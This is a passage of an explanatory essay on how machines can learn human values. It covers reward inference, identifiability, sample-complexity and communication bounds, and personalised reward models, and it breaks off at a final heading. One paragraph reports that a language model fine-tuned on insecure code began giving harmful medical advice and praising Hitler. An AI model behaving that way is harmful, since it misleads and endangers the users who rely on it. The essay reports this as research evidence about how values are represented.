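People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that humans share assumptions about which goals are likely and what behaviour counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and argue that designers must build some of them into any machine that infers values.

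Designers who use the Bradley–Terry model already assume that people are more likely to choose the answer they value more. If we reversed the sign in the model's formula, it would fit the same comparisons equally well, but every score would be reversed.

Such assumptions can work well. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a project that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16–24%. Choosing a route is probably a favourable case, since people get frequent feedback and have little reason to act against their own goals.

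The smoker is a less favourable case. Suppose she accepts 90% of the cigarettes people offer her. A model that treats her as rational apart from random error will score accepting about 2.2 points above refusing, because $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$. More offers will make this estimate more precise but won't correct it. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), when the model of behaviour is wrong, the reward it implies is still well defined but may not be the person's own.

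In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) expect every practical model of human behaviour to be somewhat wrong. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models caused large errors in the inferred reward and more accurate models reduced these errors. So designers may not need a perfect account of human irrationality, but they need to know which errors matter.

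A machine could also learn how people plan from cases where their goals are known, as *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes. This assumes that someone identified those goals correctly and that other people plan in similar ways. In an interview with Filan (2020), the AI researcher Rohin Shah described trying to learn people's biases and goals together. According to Skalse and Abate, his team found significant practical difficulties in learning them in separate steps.

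Pretraining exposes a language model to many human judgements about which actions are mistakes. The essay on the information argument suggests that if a machine understands human concepts, a simple reference to them might supply most of the assumptions needed to infer values from behaviour. The instructions could then be short, but designers would still have to choose whose judgements to follow when people disagree.

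### Words and brains as evidence

The most obvious remedy is to believe the smoker when she says she wants to stop, which requires assuming that people usually tell the truth about what they want, at least when they are calm and have nothing to gain by lying. Without this assumption, her words aren't evidence about her goals, because speaking is also an action. The policy already includes what she says, and every degenerate pair accounts for it. The assumption is short and most people accept it, but it isn't always reliable. In the choice-blindness experiments, people explained choices they hadn't made.

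Knowledge of the brain could reveal more about a person's values than the policy does, because the policy describes only what the person does. In an appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confident play that he will win. She calls in either case, so the call doesn't show which of these opposite goals she has.

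If we could read Alice's decision procedure, we might find that she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, which would suggest that she wants the money. If she instead estimated the chance from Bob's manner and called when it was below one half, that would suggest that she wants to lose. But we would need to know which part of the procedure represents her chance of winning, and nobody has labelled the parts of a brain in this way.

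Even with labels, someone would have to decide which parts count as her values. *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* treats feelings of reward as evidence about a person's values, but evidence that can be discounted when something else explains the feeling. For example, a person disgusted by escamoles, a dish made from ant larvae, might discount the disgust because they know they recoil from all insects. The smoker might discount her craving in the same way. Brain data could probably rule out the degenerate pairs as accounts of how her behaviour arises, but even a precise scan of the craving wouldn't settle whether it was one of her values or an obstacle to them.

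### Limits on computing

Limiting a learner's computing time helped to separate structure from detail, and it might also help here. In the degenerate pair where the person wants to do exactly what they do, the planner checks every available action, and each check requires running the policy again. With twenty actions, this takes about twenty times as long as running the policy once.

One standard measure of complexity adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program, so the delay adds only about 4.3 bits. A stricter measure adds the running time itself, but neither measure excludes the pair with a reward of zero, because that pair runs the policy only once. Mindermann and Armstrong also show that a planner able to read the reward function's code can avoid the repeated checks by finding the policy in that code and running it directly.

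Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help, because the degenerate pairs include one with a trivial planner and one with a trivial reward function. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the pairs in the table, but not mixtures that use one degenerate pair in some situations and another in the rest.

### When the planner is known

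Researchers call a reward function partially identifiable if behaviour narrows it down to a set of candidates but not to a single one. This happens even when the learner knows the planner. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) gives the general reason: a learner cannot tell two reward functions apart if both lead to the same behaviour under the planner it assumes.

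Suppose someone turns left every morning to reach a bakery, instead of right towards a park. The bread may be worth 10 to them, or the bread may be worth 4 and turning left itself worth 6. Either way, turning left brings a total of 10 and turning right brings nothing. If the bakery and the park swapped places, someone who valued only the bread would turn right. Someone who also liked turning left would still turn left, since that is worth 6 to them and the bread only 4.

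The general form of this ambiguity, as Rawat and Rust give it, is

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} h(s')\,p(s' \mid s,a) - h(s)$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in situation $s$, $\beta$ is how much the person values the next step relative to this one, and $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance that the action leads to situation $s'$ (this $p$ is not the planner). The function $h$ can be any function of the situation. It adds a bonus for reaching a situation and removes it on leaving, so behaviour stays the same as long as actions keep the same consequences. In the example, $h$ is 6 at the bakery and zero elsewhere, with $\beta = 1$.

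The ambiguity is greater if the learner also has to infer the person's beliefs and $\beta$. The smoker, for instance, may not believe that her brand is harmful. With ten situations and two actions in each, behaviour fixes 10 numbers, but by Rawat and Rust's count the learner has to find 211.

Observing more behaviour can resolve the bakery ambiguity, but not uncertainty about the planner. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that a learner can identify someone's reward function, up to a constant, by watching them in two sufficiently different environments. The learner must already know how the person plans and what they believe. The learner doesn't always have to choose between candidate reward functions, because some predictions about new situations are the same under all of them.

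Changing someone's situation can sometimes also expose a bias. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) model a user who repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail. If the user overlooks half of all successes, options that succeed 80% and 60% of the time seem to succeed 40% and 30% of the time. An unbiased user whose options had those lower rates would behave identically, so a machine cannot distinguish the two users from their choices alone.

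The machine could instead make a favoured option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user would abandon it, while one with confirmation bias, who tends to see its failures as successes, would keep choosing it. This wouldn't identify the user who overlooks successes, because that user sees failures correctly. The test for confirmation bias works only because Biechy and colleagues specify in advance how each kind of user learns and chooses. Without that assumption, a user who kept choosing the failing option might just like it.

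### Bits that more behaviour can't supply

One honest answer can tell a learner an arbitrary detail, such as a preference for blue mugs. Whether the smoker's cigarettes are choices or mistakes may also take only one bit to state, but a complete record of her behaviour doesn't contain that bit. She can tell the learner which they are, but this helps only if the learner already has some reason to believe her.

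Inferring what a person values therefore requires prior assumptions about how to read their behaviour. There may be far fewer of these assumptions than arbitrary details, because each person adds more details, while an assumption such as "people usually mean what they say" can apply to nearly everyone. But collecting more comparisons can't replace the assumptions. Even if a reward model predicted every choice that chatbot users made, its developers would still have to decide whether those users valued confident answers or preferred them because of an error in judgement.

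## How many examples does it take to learn the structure?

Once a learner has assumptions that let it infer preferences from choices, the amount of data starts to matter. The person with a million preferences mostly followed a 200-bit rule. The number of examples needed to find such a rule, called its sample complexity, depends on how many candidate rules there are, not on how many preferences the rule covers.

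### Ruling out the wrong rules

Suppose a learner has a list $H$ of candidate rules, one of which is correct. It sees the person's answers to $m$ questions picked at random, then adopts any rule that fits them all. Call a rule bad if it would answer more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of such questions wrongly. A bad rule fits one random answer with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, so it fits all $m$ with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. With at most $|H|$ bad rules, the chance that any of them survives is below $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. To keep this chance below $\delta$, it is enough that

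$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

There are $2^{200}$ strings of 200 bits, so for the 200-bit rule $\ln|H|$ is about 139. For an error rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence ($\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$), about 2,830 examples are enough, even if the rule covers a billion preferences.

Computer scientists call this probably approximately correct, or PAC, learning. As Salant (2007) explains for data about choices, the examples must be drawn independently at random from a fixed distribution. The guarantee applies only to new questions from the same distribution, so a learner that has seen 2,830 everyday choices has no guarantee of correctly predicting what the person would want in a catastrophe.

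The calculation also assumes that some rule fits every answer. The 10,000 open cases prevent this, because a 200-bit rule can do no better than chance on them, so even the correct rule will be wrong about 0.5% of the time. The learner can instead adopt whichever rule makes the fewest mistakes on the examples. By a similar argument, about 5,750 examples are then enough, because the correct rule will almost certainly be wrong on less than 1% of them and every bad rule on more than 1%.

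Learning the arbitrary detail this way takes far longer. If questions keep arriving at random from the million, the learner will still not have seen a fraction $e^{-m/1{,}000{,}000}$ of the open cases after $m$ questions. Reducing the error rate from 0.5% to 0.1% therefore takes about 1.6 million examples, though a learner that could choose its questions would need far fewer.

The bound assumes unlimited computing power, since no machine could check $2^{200}$ rules one by one. It also shows how much prior knowledge helps. With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, a hundred examples are guaranteed to be enough only if the learner is choosing among about seven rules or fewer. If a pupil reliably learns the word "cruel" from a hundred labelled cases, her upbringing and her teachers' explanations have probably already ruled out nearly all the alternatives.

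### Total error over a long sequence

The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff found a bound that needs neither a fixed list of rules nor random questions. His predictor uses every program that assigns probabilities to the next answer. A program of $\ell$ bits starts with weight $2^{-\ell}$, and after each answer the predictor multiplies that weight by the probability the program assigned to the answer. Its prediction is the weighted average of the programs' probabilities.

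Let $\mu$ be the true source of the answers, $K(\mu)$ the length of the shortest program for it, and $M$ the predictor. Because that program is part of the average, for any sequence of answers $x$

$$M(x) \ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x)$$

Taking logarithms, the predictor's total loss exceeds that of someone who knew the source by at most $K(\mu)$ bits, however long the sequence. In 1978 Solomonoff derived a limit on the errors in the probabilities themselves:

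$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[(M_t - \mu_t)^2\right] \le \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the true probability that answer $t$ is yes, and $M_t$ is the predicted one.

For the rule-follower, the source is the rule plus a fair coin for the open cases, so $K(\mu)$ is about 200 bits and the sum is at most about 69. Each wrong guess in a case the rule governs adds at least one bit to the predictor's loss, so on average it will make at most 200 such mistakes across the million questions, whatever their order. It will also get about half the open cases wrong, as would anyone who hadn't seen them.

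The limit applies to how many mistakes the predictor makes, not when it makes them. A predictor could be right for years and then make most of its 200 mistakes when people first ask it about something unusual. Nobody can run Solomonoff's predictor, because it would have to run every program. But a weighted vote over a finite list of rules has a similar guarantee.

### What consistency alone saves

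A learner may know nothing about what someone likes except that their choices are consistent. Suppose a restaurant has 20 dishes and offers a different selection each day. A diner's choice function specifies which dish they would pick from every possible menu. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, describe the simplest explanation of such choices, which is that the diner has a single ranking of the dishes and always picks the highest-ranked one available.

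There are about a million possible menus. If the diner's choices from them were unrelated, recording them all would take about 3.4 million bits, and seeing some would reveal nothing about the rest. But if the choices follow a ranking of the dishes, about 61 bits are enough to specify them, because there are only $20!$ rankings. The basic bound implies that about 910 examples are enough to predict 95% of the diner's choices, with 95% confidence.

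The basic bound grows roughly as $n \ln n$ for $n$ options. *Learnability and rationality of choice* (Kalai, 2003) improves on this by proving that a number of examples proportional to $n$ is enough. The diner could have ranked the dishes at random, in which case the 61 bits that specify the ranking would be pure detail. A learner could still apply them to a million menus, because the diner chooses consistently.

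A group can lack this kind of consistency even if every member has it. In an example from Salant, a learner knows how a three-member committee chooses between every pair of five options except 1 and 5. All nine choices fit the ranking 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, so a single person with a consistent ranking who made them would also choose 1 over 5. But a committee that decides by majority vote can make the same nine choices and pick 5 over 1. This happens if one member ranks the options 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, another ranks them 5, 1, 2, 3, 4, and the third ranks them 2, 3, 4, 5, 1.

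In an earlier version of his paper, Kalai (2001) conjectured that choices that genuinely combine the preferences of a large society are never learnable, meaning that the number of examples needed grows faster than any fixed power of the number of options. If so, a society's collective choices could be much harder to learn than any one member's preferences.

Looser theories of choice may fit real people better, but they need more data. *Learnability and Models of Decision Making under Uncertainty* studies this trade-off for expected utility theory and two generalisations of it, using the VC dimension, which is the largest number of questions for which a model can produce every possible pattern of answers. It replaces $\ln|H|$ when a model has infinitely many settings. If people score options by a weighted sum of $k$ known features, the VC dimension for pairwise comparisons is at most $k$,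 so the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of features.

### Do human values have few dimensions?

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, an essay from the LessWrong community, argues that machines can learn human values only because evolution compressed motivation into a few channels. It supports this with a bound on how many demonstrations a machine needs to learn by watching an expert.

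The bound comes from Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). They assume the expert's reward at each step is a weighted sum of $k$ known features, such as which lane a car is in. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. A reward $t$ steps away counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as an immediate one. The machine measures how much of each feature the expert collects on average, then looks for a way of acting that collects nearly the same amounts. If it succeeds, it does nearly as well as the expert by the expert's own standards, even if it never finds the right weights.

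This avoids some of the ambiguity in inferring rewards, but it also copies the expert's mistakes. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, point out that when the expert does badly, such a machine is guaranteed to do almost as badly. A machine that learned from the smoker who wants to stop would learn to accept cigarettes on Mondays.

To come within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's total reward with probability $1-\delta$, Abbeel and Ng show that it suffices to see

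$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

demonstrations. The essay sets $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. That gives about $1.2 \times 10^8$ demonstrations for 10 features and $2.1 \times 10^{10}$ for 1,000. If learning complex values takes at least 20 billion samples, the essay concludes, we are doomed.

But the formula shows how many examples are enough, not that fewer would fail. The essay also describes $\varepsilon = 0.1$ as a 10% tolerance. Rewards can be as high as 1 at every step, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ the discounted total can reach 100, and 0.1 is 0.1% of that. A 10% tolerance would be $\varepsilon = 10$, which divides both figures by 10,000.

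A better analysis also shrinks the gap between 10 features and 1,000. Because the weights add up to at most 1, the error in the total reward can't exceed the largest error in any single feature, so the measurements don't have to become more precise as features are added. Syed and Schapire's bound therefore grows only with the logarithm of $k$. They present it for their own algorithm but believe it also holds for Abbeel and Ng's.

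| Bound and tolerance | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng, 0.1% | 120 million | 21 billion |
| Abbeel and Ng, 10% | 12,000 | 2.1 million |
| Syed and Schapire, 10% | 11,000 | 19,000 |

The last row leaves out small allowances for computing errors. On these figures, increasing the number of features a hundredfold less than doubles the number of demonstrations required.

Even these numbers are far above what Abbeel and Ng needed in practice. In one experiment, an expert moved around a grid divided into 64 regions, a few of which gave rewards that the machine couldn't see. With a tolerance of 10%, their bound would require about 100,000 demonstrations, but a few were enough to approach the expert's performance. In another, one of the researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, including one in which he tried to hit as many other cars as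 possible. The machine learned a recognisable version of each style from its single demonstration.

The essay seems right that fewer dimensions make learning easier. When Abbeel and Ng told the machine which regions of the grid gave rewards, it needed fewer demonstrations. But the bounds don't support the claim that values with a thousand dimensions would be impossible to learn.

The essay also proposes a test. If values have about ten dimensions, a model's accuracy should stop improving much after roughly 150 pairwise comparisons. The test would be worth trying, but the result could be misleading, because accuracy might level off either because the model has learned everything there is to learn or because what remains is arbitrary detail that a few features can't capture.

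### One direction and one elephant

A commenter on the essay offers further evidence that values have few dimensions. A language model trained to write insecure code may also start giving harmful medical advice and praising Hitler. Researchers have found that one or a few directions among the model's internal numbers often control this change, as if the model had a single scale running from good to evil.

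Another commenter replies that a single direction isn't a short description. A model probably has only one or a few directions for "elephant" too, but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it one 16-bit number. The direction works only because the rest of the network already represents what elephants are. Similarly, the direction for goodness shows how the model rates something on a scale it has already learned. The number of such directions doesn't determine how many examples it took to learn the scale.

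The first commenter largely accepts this and suggests that the description of goodness is in the weights connected to that direction. Some models with eight billion parameters have a decent grasp of goodness, so the description would be at most about 8 gigabytes long, and other knowledge takes up much of that space.

The same objection applies to the bounds for $k$ features, which count the examples needed to find the weights when someone has already supplied the features. That is a modest assumption for a feature like "the car is in the left lane", but a feature like "the reply is kind" may contain nearly all the information, and learning it could take much more data than learning its weight.

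In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2024), Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested how much a learner's starting representation matters. They collected people's moral ratings of 50 actions and gave each simulated learner a fixed table of how similar the actions were. In each of 1,000 rounds, a learner chose one of ten actions and received a noisy version of its rating. Learners whose similarity tables were closer to people's judgements learned the ratings faster and chose fewer bad actions. McDowell's pupil has the same advantage because she shares her teachers' sense of what is similar to what.

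### More answers or more people

The bounds so far apply to examples from a single source. A company that trains a reward model collects examples from many raters, and wants the model to work for customers who never rated anything. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) analyses how the number of raters and the number of answers from each affect how well this works.

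Suppose $R$ randomly chosen raters each judge $n$ comparisons, and we measure a predictor's average loss on their answers, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the difference between this measured loss and the predictor's true loss across the whole population is at most

$$\frac{1}{3R}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18gR\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}\right], \qquad g = \ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

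$V_{\text{within}}$ is how much the loss varies across comparisons for the same person, and $V_{\text{between}}$ is how much people's average losses differ. More answers from each rater reduce only the $V_{\text{within}}$ term. Reducing the $V_{\text{between}}$ term requires more raters, because more answers from the same group can't reveal how other people differ from it.

If $V_{\text{within}}$ is 0.2, $V_{\text{between}}$ is 0.02 and $\delta$ is 0.05, the bound gives these results:

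| Raters | Answers from each | Largest likely difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.054 |
| 100 | unlimited | 0.053 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.018 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.013 |

The first, third and fourth rows all use 10,000 answers. Spreading those answers over 10,000 people reduces the uncertainty by about three-quarters, while collecting unlimited further answers from the original 100 people barely changes it.

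This table applies to a predictor chosen in advance. To cover the best predictor in a family, Barreto and colleagues add the logarithm of the family's effective size to $g$, much as $\ln|H|$ appears in the basic bound. The bound is lowest with one answer per person, but a developer may still want several, because one answer reveals little about how a person's preferences fit together.

### Fitting shared features to a new person

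A separate reward model for each customer would typically need thousands of that person's comparisons. Barreto and colleagues instead assume that people judge replies by the same features but give them different weights. The reward for person $h$ is

$$r_h(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_{h,i}\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ the reply, and $\phi_i$ the features. Training on many raters' comparisons, each labelled with who made it, produces the features and every rater's weights together. For a new person, the features stay fixed and the learner has to fit only $d$ weights, which is an ordinary logistic regression.

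The test used 500 new simulated users. Each user liked or disliked 13 properties of a reply, such as its length or number of adverbs, and the model had to learn useful features itself. With ten comparisons from a new user, it predicted about 70% of that user's other choices. Results were good with thirty comparisons and improved little with more. Two large language models given ten of the user's choices as examples did no better than chance. Fitting new weights to the features of an ordinary reward model didn't help either. That model was trained on the same comparisons, but without labels showing who made them, and pooling everyone's answers seems to have removed the differences that the new weights were meant to capture.

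Specifying one of these users takes only 13 bits, so a learner with suitable features should need few examples. Barreto and colleagues also ran a less artificial test, using eight or ten existing reward models in place of people. After 50 comparisons from the reward model left out of training, their method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) presents nearly the same method, developed independently and called PReF. PReF needs 10 to 20 answers from a new user, about 25 times fewer than a separate model needs for the same performance, partly because it chooses informative questions. In a trial with 28 volunteers, each person made 15 comparisons to train the model and then 15 more to test it. The volunteers preferred personalised replies to GPT-4o's standard ones 67% of the time (95%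 confidence interval 57% to 77%). That is encouraging for so few answers, although the features came from simulated users and the sample was small.

On an expanded version of PRISM, using more than six shared features brought little benefit. This is only weak evidence that preferences have few dimensions, because the model had just 40 answers from each user, which may be too few to estimate more weights accurately. The original participants had also rarely judged the same replies, so Shenfeld and colleagues used language models to add the missing judgements. Six features may be enough to describe these simulated judgements but too few to describe the preferences of real people.

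*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of having few answers from each person. Its method, VRF, represents a new user's preferences as a range of plausible weights rather than a single set, and the range narrows as answers come in. VRF also uses patterns learned from other users to estimate which weights are likely. Lee, Kweon and colleagues compared it with PReF, LoRe, VPL and PAL. Like PReF, LoRe combines shared reward functions. VPL infers a hidden summary of each user from their answers, and PAL scores a reply by its distance from the user's ideal.

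| Method | Simulated users seen in training | New simulated users | New PRISM users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 90.3% | 90.5% | 60.2% |
| VPL | 86.4% | 86.9% | 58.8% |
| PAL | 88.8% | 89.3% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 89.4% | 88.6% | 59.7% |
| PReF | 94.4% | 81.1% | – |
| VRF | 95.6% | 95.1% | 61.6% |

The simulated users have the most diverse tastes. PReF accurately predicts the choices of users it trained on, but for new users it does worse than an unpersonalised model, which treats everyone alike. VRF avoids this drop and makes roughly half as many errors as the unpersonalised model.

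For PRISM's real participants, the improvement is only 1.4 percentage points. If mistakes follow no pattern, this gain raises the information saved per comparison from about 0.030 bits to 0.039. PRISM averages 5.7 conversations per person, which leaves little to learn from. Noise may also account for many of the errors.

### Tastes outside the shared features

These methods learn quickly because they assume that everyone's tastes are combinations of the same few features. Six weights at 5 bits each hold 30 bits of information about a person. The person with a million preferences has 10,000 bits of personal detail, and the six weights would miss nearly all of it.

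More demonstrations or comparisons can't recover a taste that the features don't represent. Syed and Schapire's bound includes a term for this. If the best combination of features misjudges the reward by up to 0.05 at each step, then with $\gamma = 0.99$ the bound on the shortfall is at least 10, a tenth of the largest possible total reward, however many times the machine watches the expert.

Adding features helps only with tastes that enough raters share. Someone who always picks the blue mug may be the only person in the training data with that preference, and a feature learned from one person's answers doesn't help predict anyone else's. Barreto and colleagues warn that with too many features, the shared model may effectively become a separate model for each rater, which would again require thousands of comparisons per person.

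The simulations can't show how much this matters. Barreto and colleagues built every user from the same 13 properties, and Shenfeld and colleagues built their main set of simulated users from seven attributes, such as preferring long or short replies. None of those users had a taste unique to that user. A real customer might have thousands of such tastes, and even a model with perfectly fitted weights couldn't predict that the mug's owner would choose blue without first seeing the owner choose.

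## How many questions must people answer?

A learner that can't infer someone's preference for the blue mug can find out by asking one question. People have limited time for answering, though, and simple counting gives a lower bound on how many answers a learner needs. A learner that asks $q$ yes/no questions can receive at most $2^q$ different sequences of answers. If the person could have more than $2^q$ different sets of preferences, at least two of those sets would produce the same answers, and the learner couldn't tell them apart. To be sure of identifying one of $|H|$ possibilities, it must therefore be prepared to ask

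$$q \ge \log_2|H|$$

questions. For the person with a million preferences, that is 200 questions for the rule and 10,000 for the detail.

### Questions that halve the possibilities

The learner can find the rule in about 200 questions only if each answer rules out about half of the remaining candidates. Suppose a dinner guest can't eat one of 1,000 foods. A host who asks whether that food is on a list of 500, then a list of 250, and so on, can identify it in ten questions. A host who can only serve one food at a time and see whether the guest eats it may need 999 attempts. A value learner that can only ask about particular cases has the same problem if the candidate rules differ from one another in only a few cases.

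Choosing the questions can still greatly reduce the number of examples needed. The guarantee for finding a rule that is at least 95% accurate took about 2,830 random examples, while 200 ideal questions would identify the rule exactly. The reduction is larger for the detail. A learner needs about 1.6 million random examples to reduce its error rate from 0.5% to 0.1%. If it already knows the rule, it can reach the same error rate by asking about 8,000 of the open cases and guessing the other 2,000. About half of those guesses will be wrong, which is 1,000 errors in a million cases.

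Mistaken answers raise the minimum. If people give the wrong answer 10% of the time, each answer carries at most about 0.53 bits, so learning all 10,200 bits takes at least 19,200 questions.

### Preferences over bundles

The number of questions can grow much faster when the value of one thing depends on what else a person has, as a left shoe is worth little without the right one. *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2006) studies auctions of $L$ different items in which a bidder may value every combination differently. There are $2^L - 1$ combinations, so with 30 items a full description of one bidder's preferences takes more than a billion numbers. The bidder would need 34 years to list them at one number a second without a break. The same arithmetic applies to ways of life that differ in 30 yes/no features, such as whether one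 has children or lives in a city.

Nisan and Segal prove that if bidders' valuations are unrestricted, finding the best way to divide the items between two bidders takes at least as much communication as fully describing one bidder's preferences. This holds even though the auctioneer only needs to know who should get what, and even if both bidders are honest.

It also holds if someone has already guessed the answer. Nisan and Segal imagine an oracle who knows every valuation and wants to prove to an outsider that a certain division is best. In general, the proof has to include a price for every bundle. A machine that had guessed people's preferences perfectly could propose the right division, but people would still have to confirm an enormous number of prices before anyone could be sure it was right. Settling for an approximately best division doesn't help much, because guaranteeing a better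 result than selling all the items as a single bundle takes a number of bits that grows exponentially with $L$.

These results concern the worst case, and assumptions about how the items interact can reduce the count enormously:

| Assumption about 30 items | Numbers needed to describe one person's preferences |
|---|---|
| Any combination may have its own value | 1,073,741,823 |
| Items may affect each other's value, but only in pairs | 465 |
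| Each item's value is independent of the others | 30 |

Some plausible assumptions about people's values still leave them with too many questions to answer. Nisan and Segal show that if the items are substitutes, meaning that a higher price for one never reduces demand for another, bidders can find the best division using one price per item and a manageable amount of communication. Under the weaker assumption that each extra item adds less value the more a person already has, finding the exact best division still takes exponential communication. When the items are identical, an exact answer takes $L$ numbers, but the number of bits needed for a close approximation grows only with the logarithm of $L$.

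### Agreement among many people and machines

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, considers $N$ agents, some human and some artificial, who have to agree about $M$ objectives. Each objective gives every situation a score between 0 and 1. The agents agree if, with high probability, any two of them expect scores within $\varepsilon$ of each other on every objective. Nayebi proves that in the worst case they have to exchange at least on the order of

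$$M N^2 \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

bits, even if they reason perfectly and have unlimited computing power. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is "inherently intractable", and that developers should instead seek agreement on a small set of objectives.

The theorem shows that some sets of objectives require this much communication, but it doesn't show that human values are among them. An earlier version of Nayebi (2025) proves the bound with an example in which each agent holds a random private number and the objective is the sum of those numbers. Different objectives use unrelated numbers, so learning about one doesn't help an agent with the others. The bound grows in proportion to $M$ because the example consists entirely of arbitrary detail. If each of the rule-follower's million preferences counted as an objective, $M$ would be a million, but 10,200 bits would still describe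 them all.

The $N^2$ seems to come from counting each pair of agents separately. In the same example, every agent could send its number to one coordinator, who would add them up and send everyone the total. That takes about $2(N-1)$ messages per objective. With 1,000 agents, 100 objectives and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the formula gives about 660 million bits with its unknown constant set to 1, while the coordinator's method needs about 1.3 million. The growth with the number of unrelated objectives therefore seems better supported than the growth with the square of the number of people.

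Nayebi derives higher bounds for narrower kinds of communication, some of which grow with the number of situations that an objective covers. Agents that learn about one another's beliefs by sampling need especially many samples to deal with rare situations. If two such agents disagree only about something that happens once in a million samples, they need about a million samples to notice. Nayebi also proves that agents in this model can always reach agreement eventually, so the bounds concern only how much communication they need.

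### Acting only where plausible models agree

A lower bound doesn't help a learner decide when to ask. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe a machine that imitates a person and decides as it goes. It has a list of models of how the person chooses, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights after each of the person's choices as Solomonoff's predictor does. At every step it does three things:

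1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
2. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability, and uses whatever probability is left over to ask the person.

Suppose one model predicts that the person will choose tea 70% of the time and coffee 30%, while another predicts 50% for each. The imitator will choose tea 50% of the time and coffee 30%, and ask the person the remaining 20% of the time. If the models gave the same probabilities, it would never ask.

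Let $\pi^d$ be the person's true policy, $w(\pi^d)$ its prior weight, $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of possible actions and $\theta_t$ the probability of asking at step $t$. Cohen and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\right] \le |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w(\pi^d)} + 12\right)$$

Because the sum of the cubes is finite, questions become rarer over time but may never stop. The true policy stays among the models the imitator uses with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w(\pi^d)$, so $\alpha$ must be well below $w(\pi^d)$. The bound therefore grows at least as fast as the fourth power of $1/w(\pi^d)$.

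A 200-bit rule might have a prior weight $w$ of $2^{-200}$, which makes the bound larger than $2^{800}$ and useless in practice. Solomonoff's limit on total error grows only with $\log(1/w)$, which is 200 here. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether a better bound is possible for their imitator.

In a small test, the imitator asked far fewer questions than the theorem's bound. It stood in for a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. Each recommendation specifies four yes/no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the agent says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives $3^{12}$, or 531,441, possible models. Clients made requests in about 12,300 of the 32,768 steps, and the imitator asked the agent about 487 times on average over 20 runs, or for roughly 4% of the requests. The theorem's bound for this test is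 about $2 \times 10^{50}$.

Clients would quit if the recommendations clearly didn't match their tastes, but none quit. The imitator was still cautious after 1,000 steps. The models it still considered plausible gave one particular recommendation probabilities between 11% and 44%, so it made that recommendation on its own only 11% of the time. Identifying the right model takes just 19 bits, but the agent's choices are partly random, so each one gives little information about which model is right.

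How quickly the questions become rare depends on how the models disagree. As Cohen and colleagues explain, if half of the models confidently predict one action and half predict another, one answer will nearly double the weight of the true model. If each wrong model differs from the true one at a different step, each answer removes only one. Arbitrary detail is simpler. With a small enough $\alpha$, the imitator would ask about each of the rule-follower's open cases only the first time it came up.

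The guarantee holds only if the true policy is on the list. Cohen and colleagues accept that this is often unrealistic, since any computer model of a person will differ from the person in some way. The imitator also copies the person's mistakes, as Abbeel and Ng's machine does.

### Avoiding mistakes that nobody can undo

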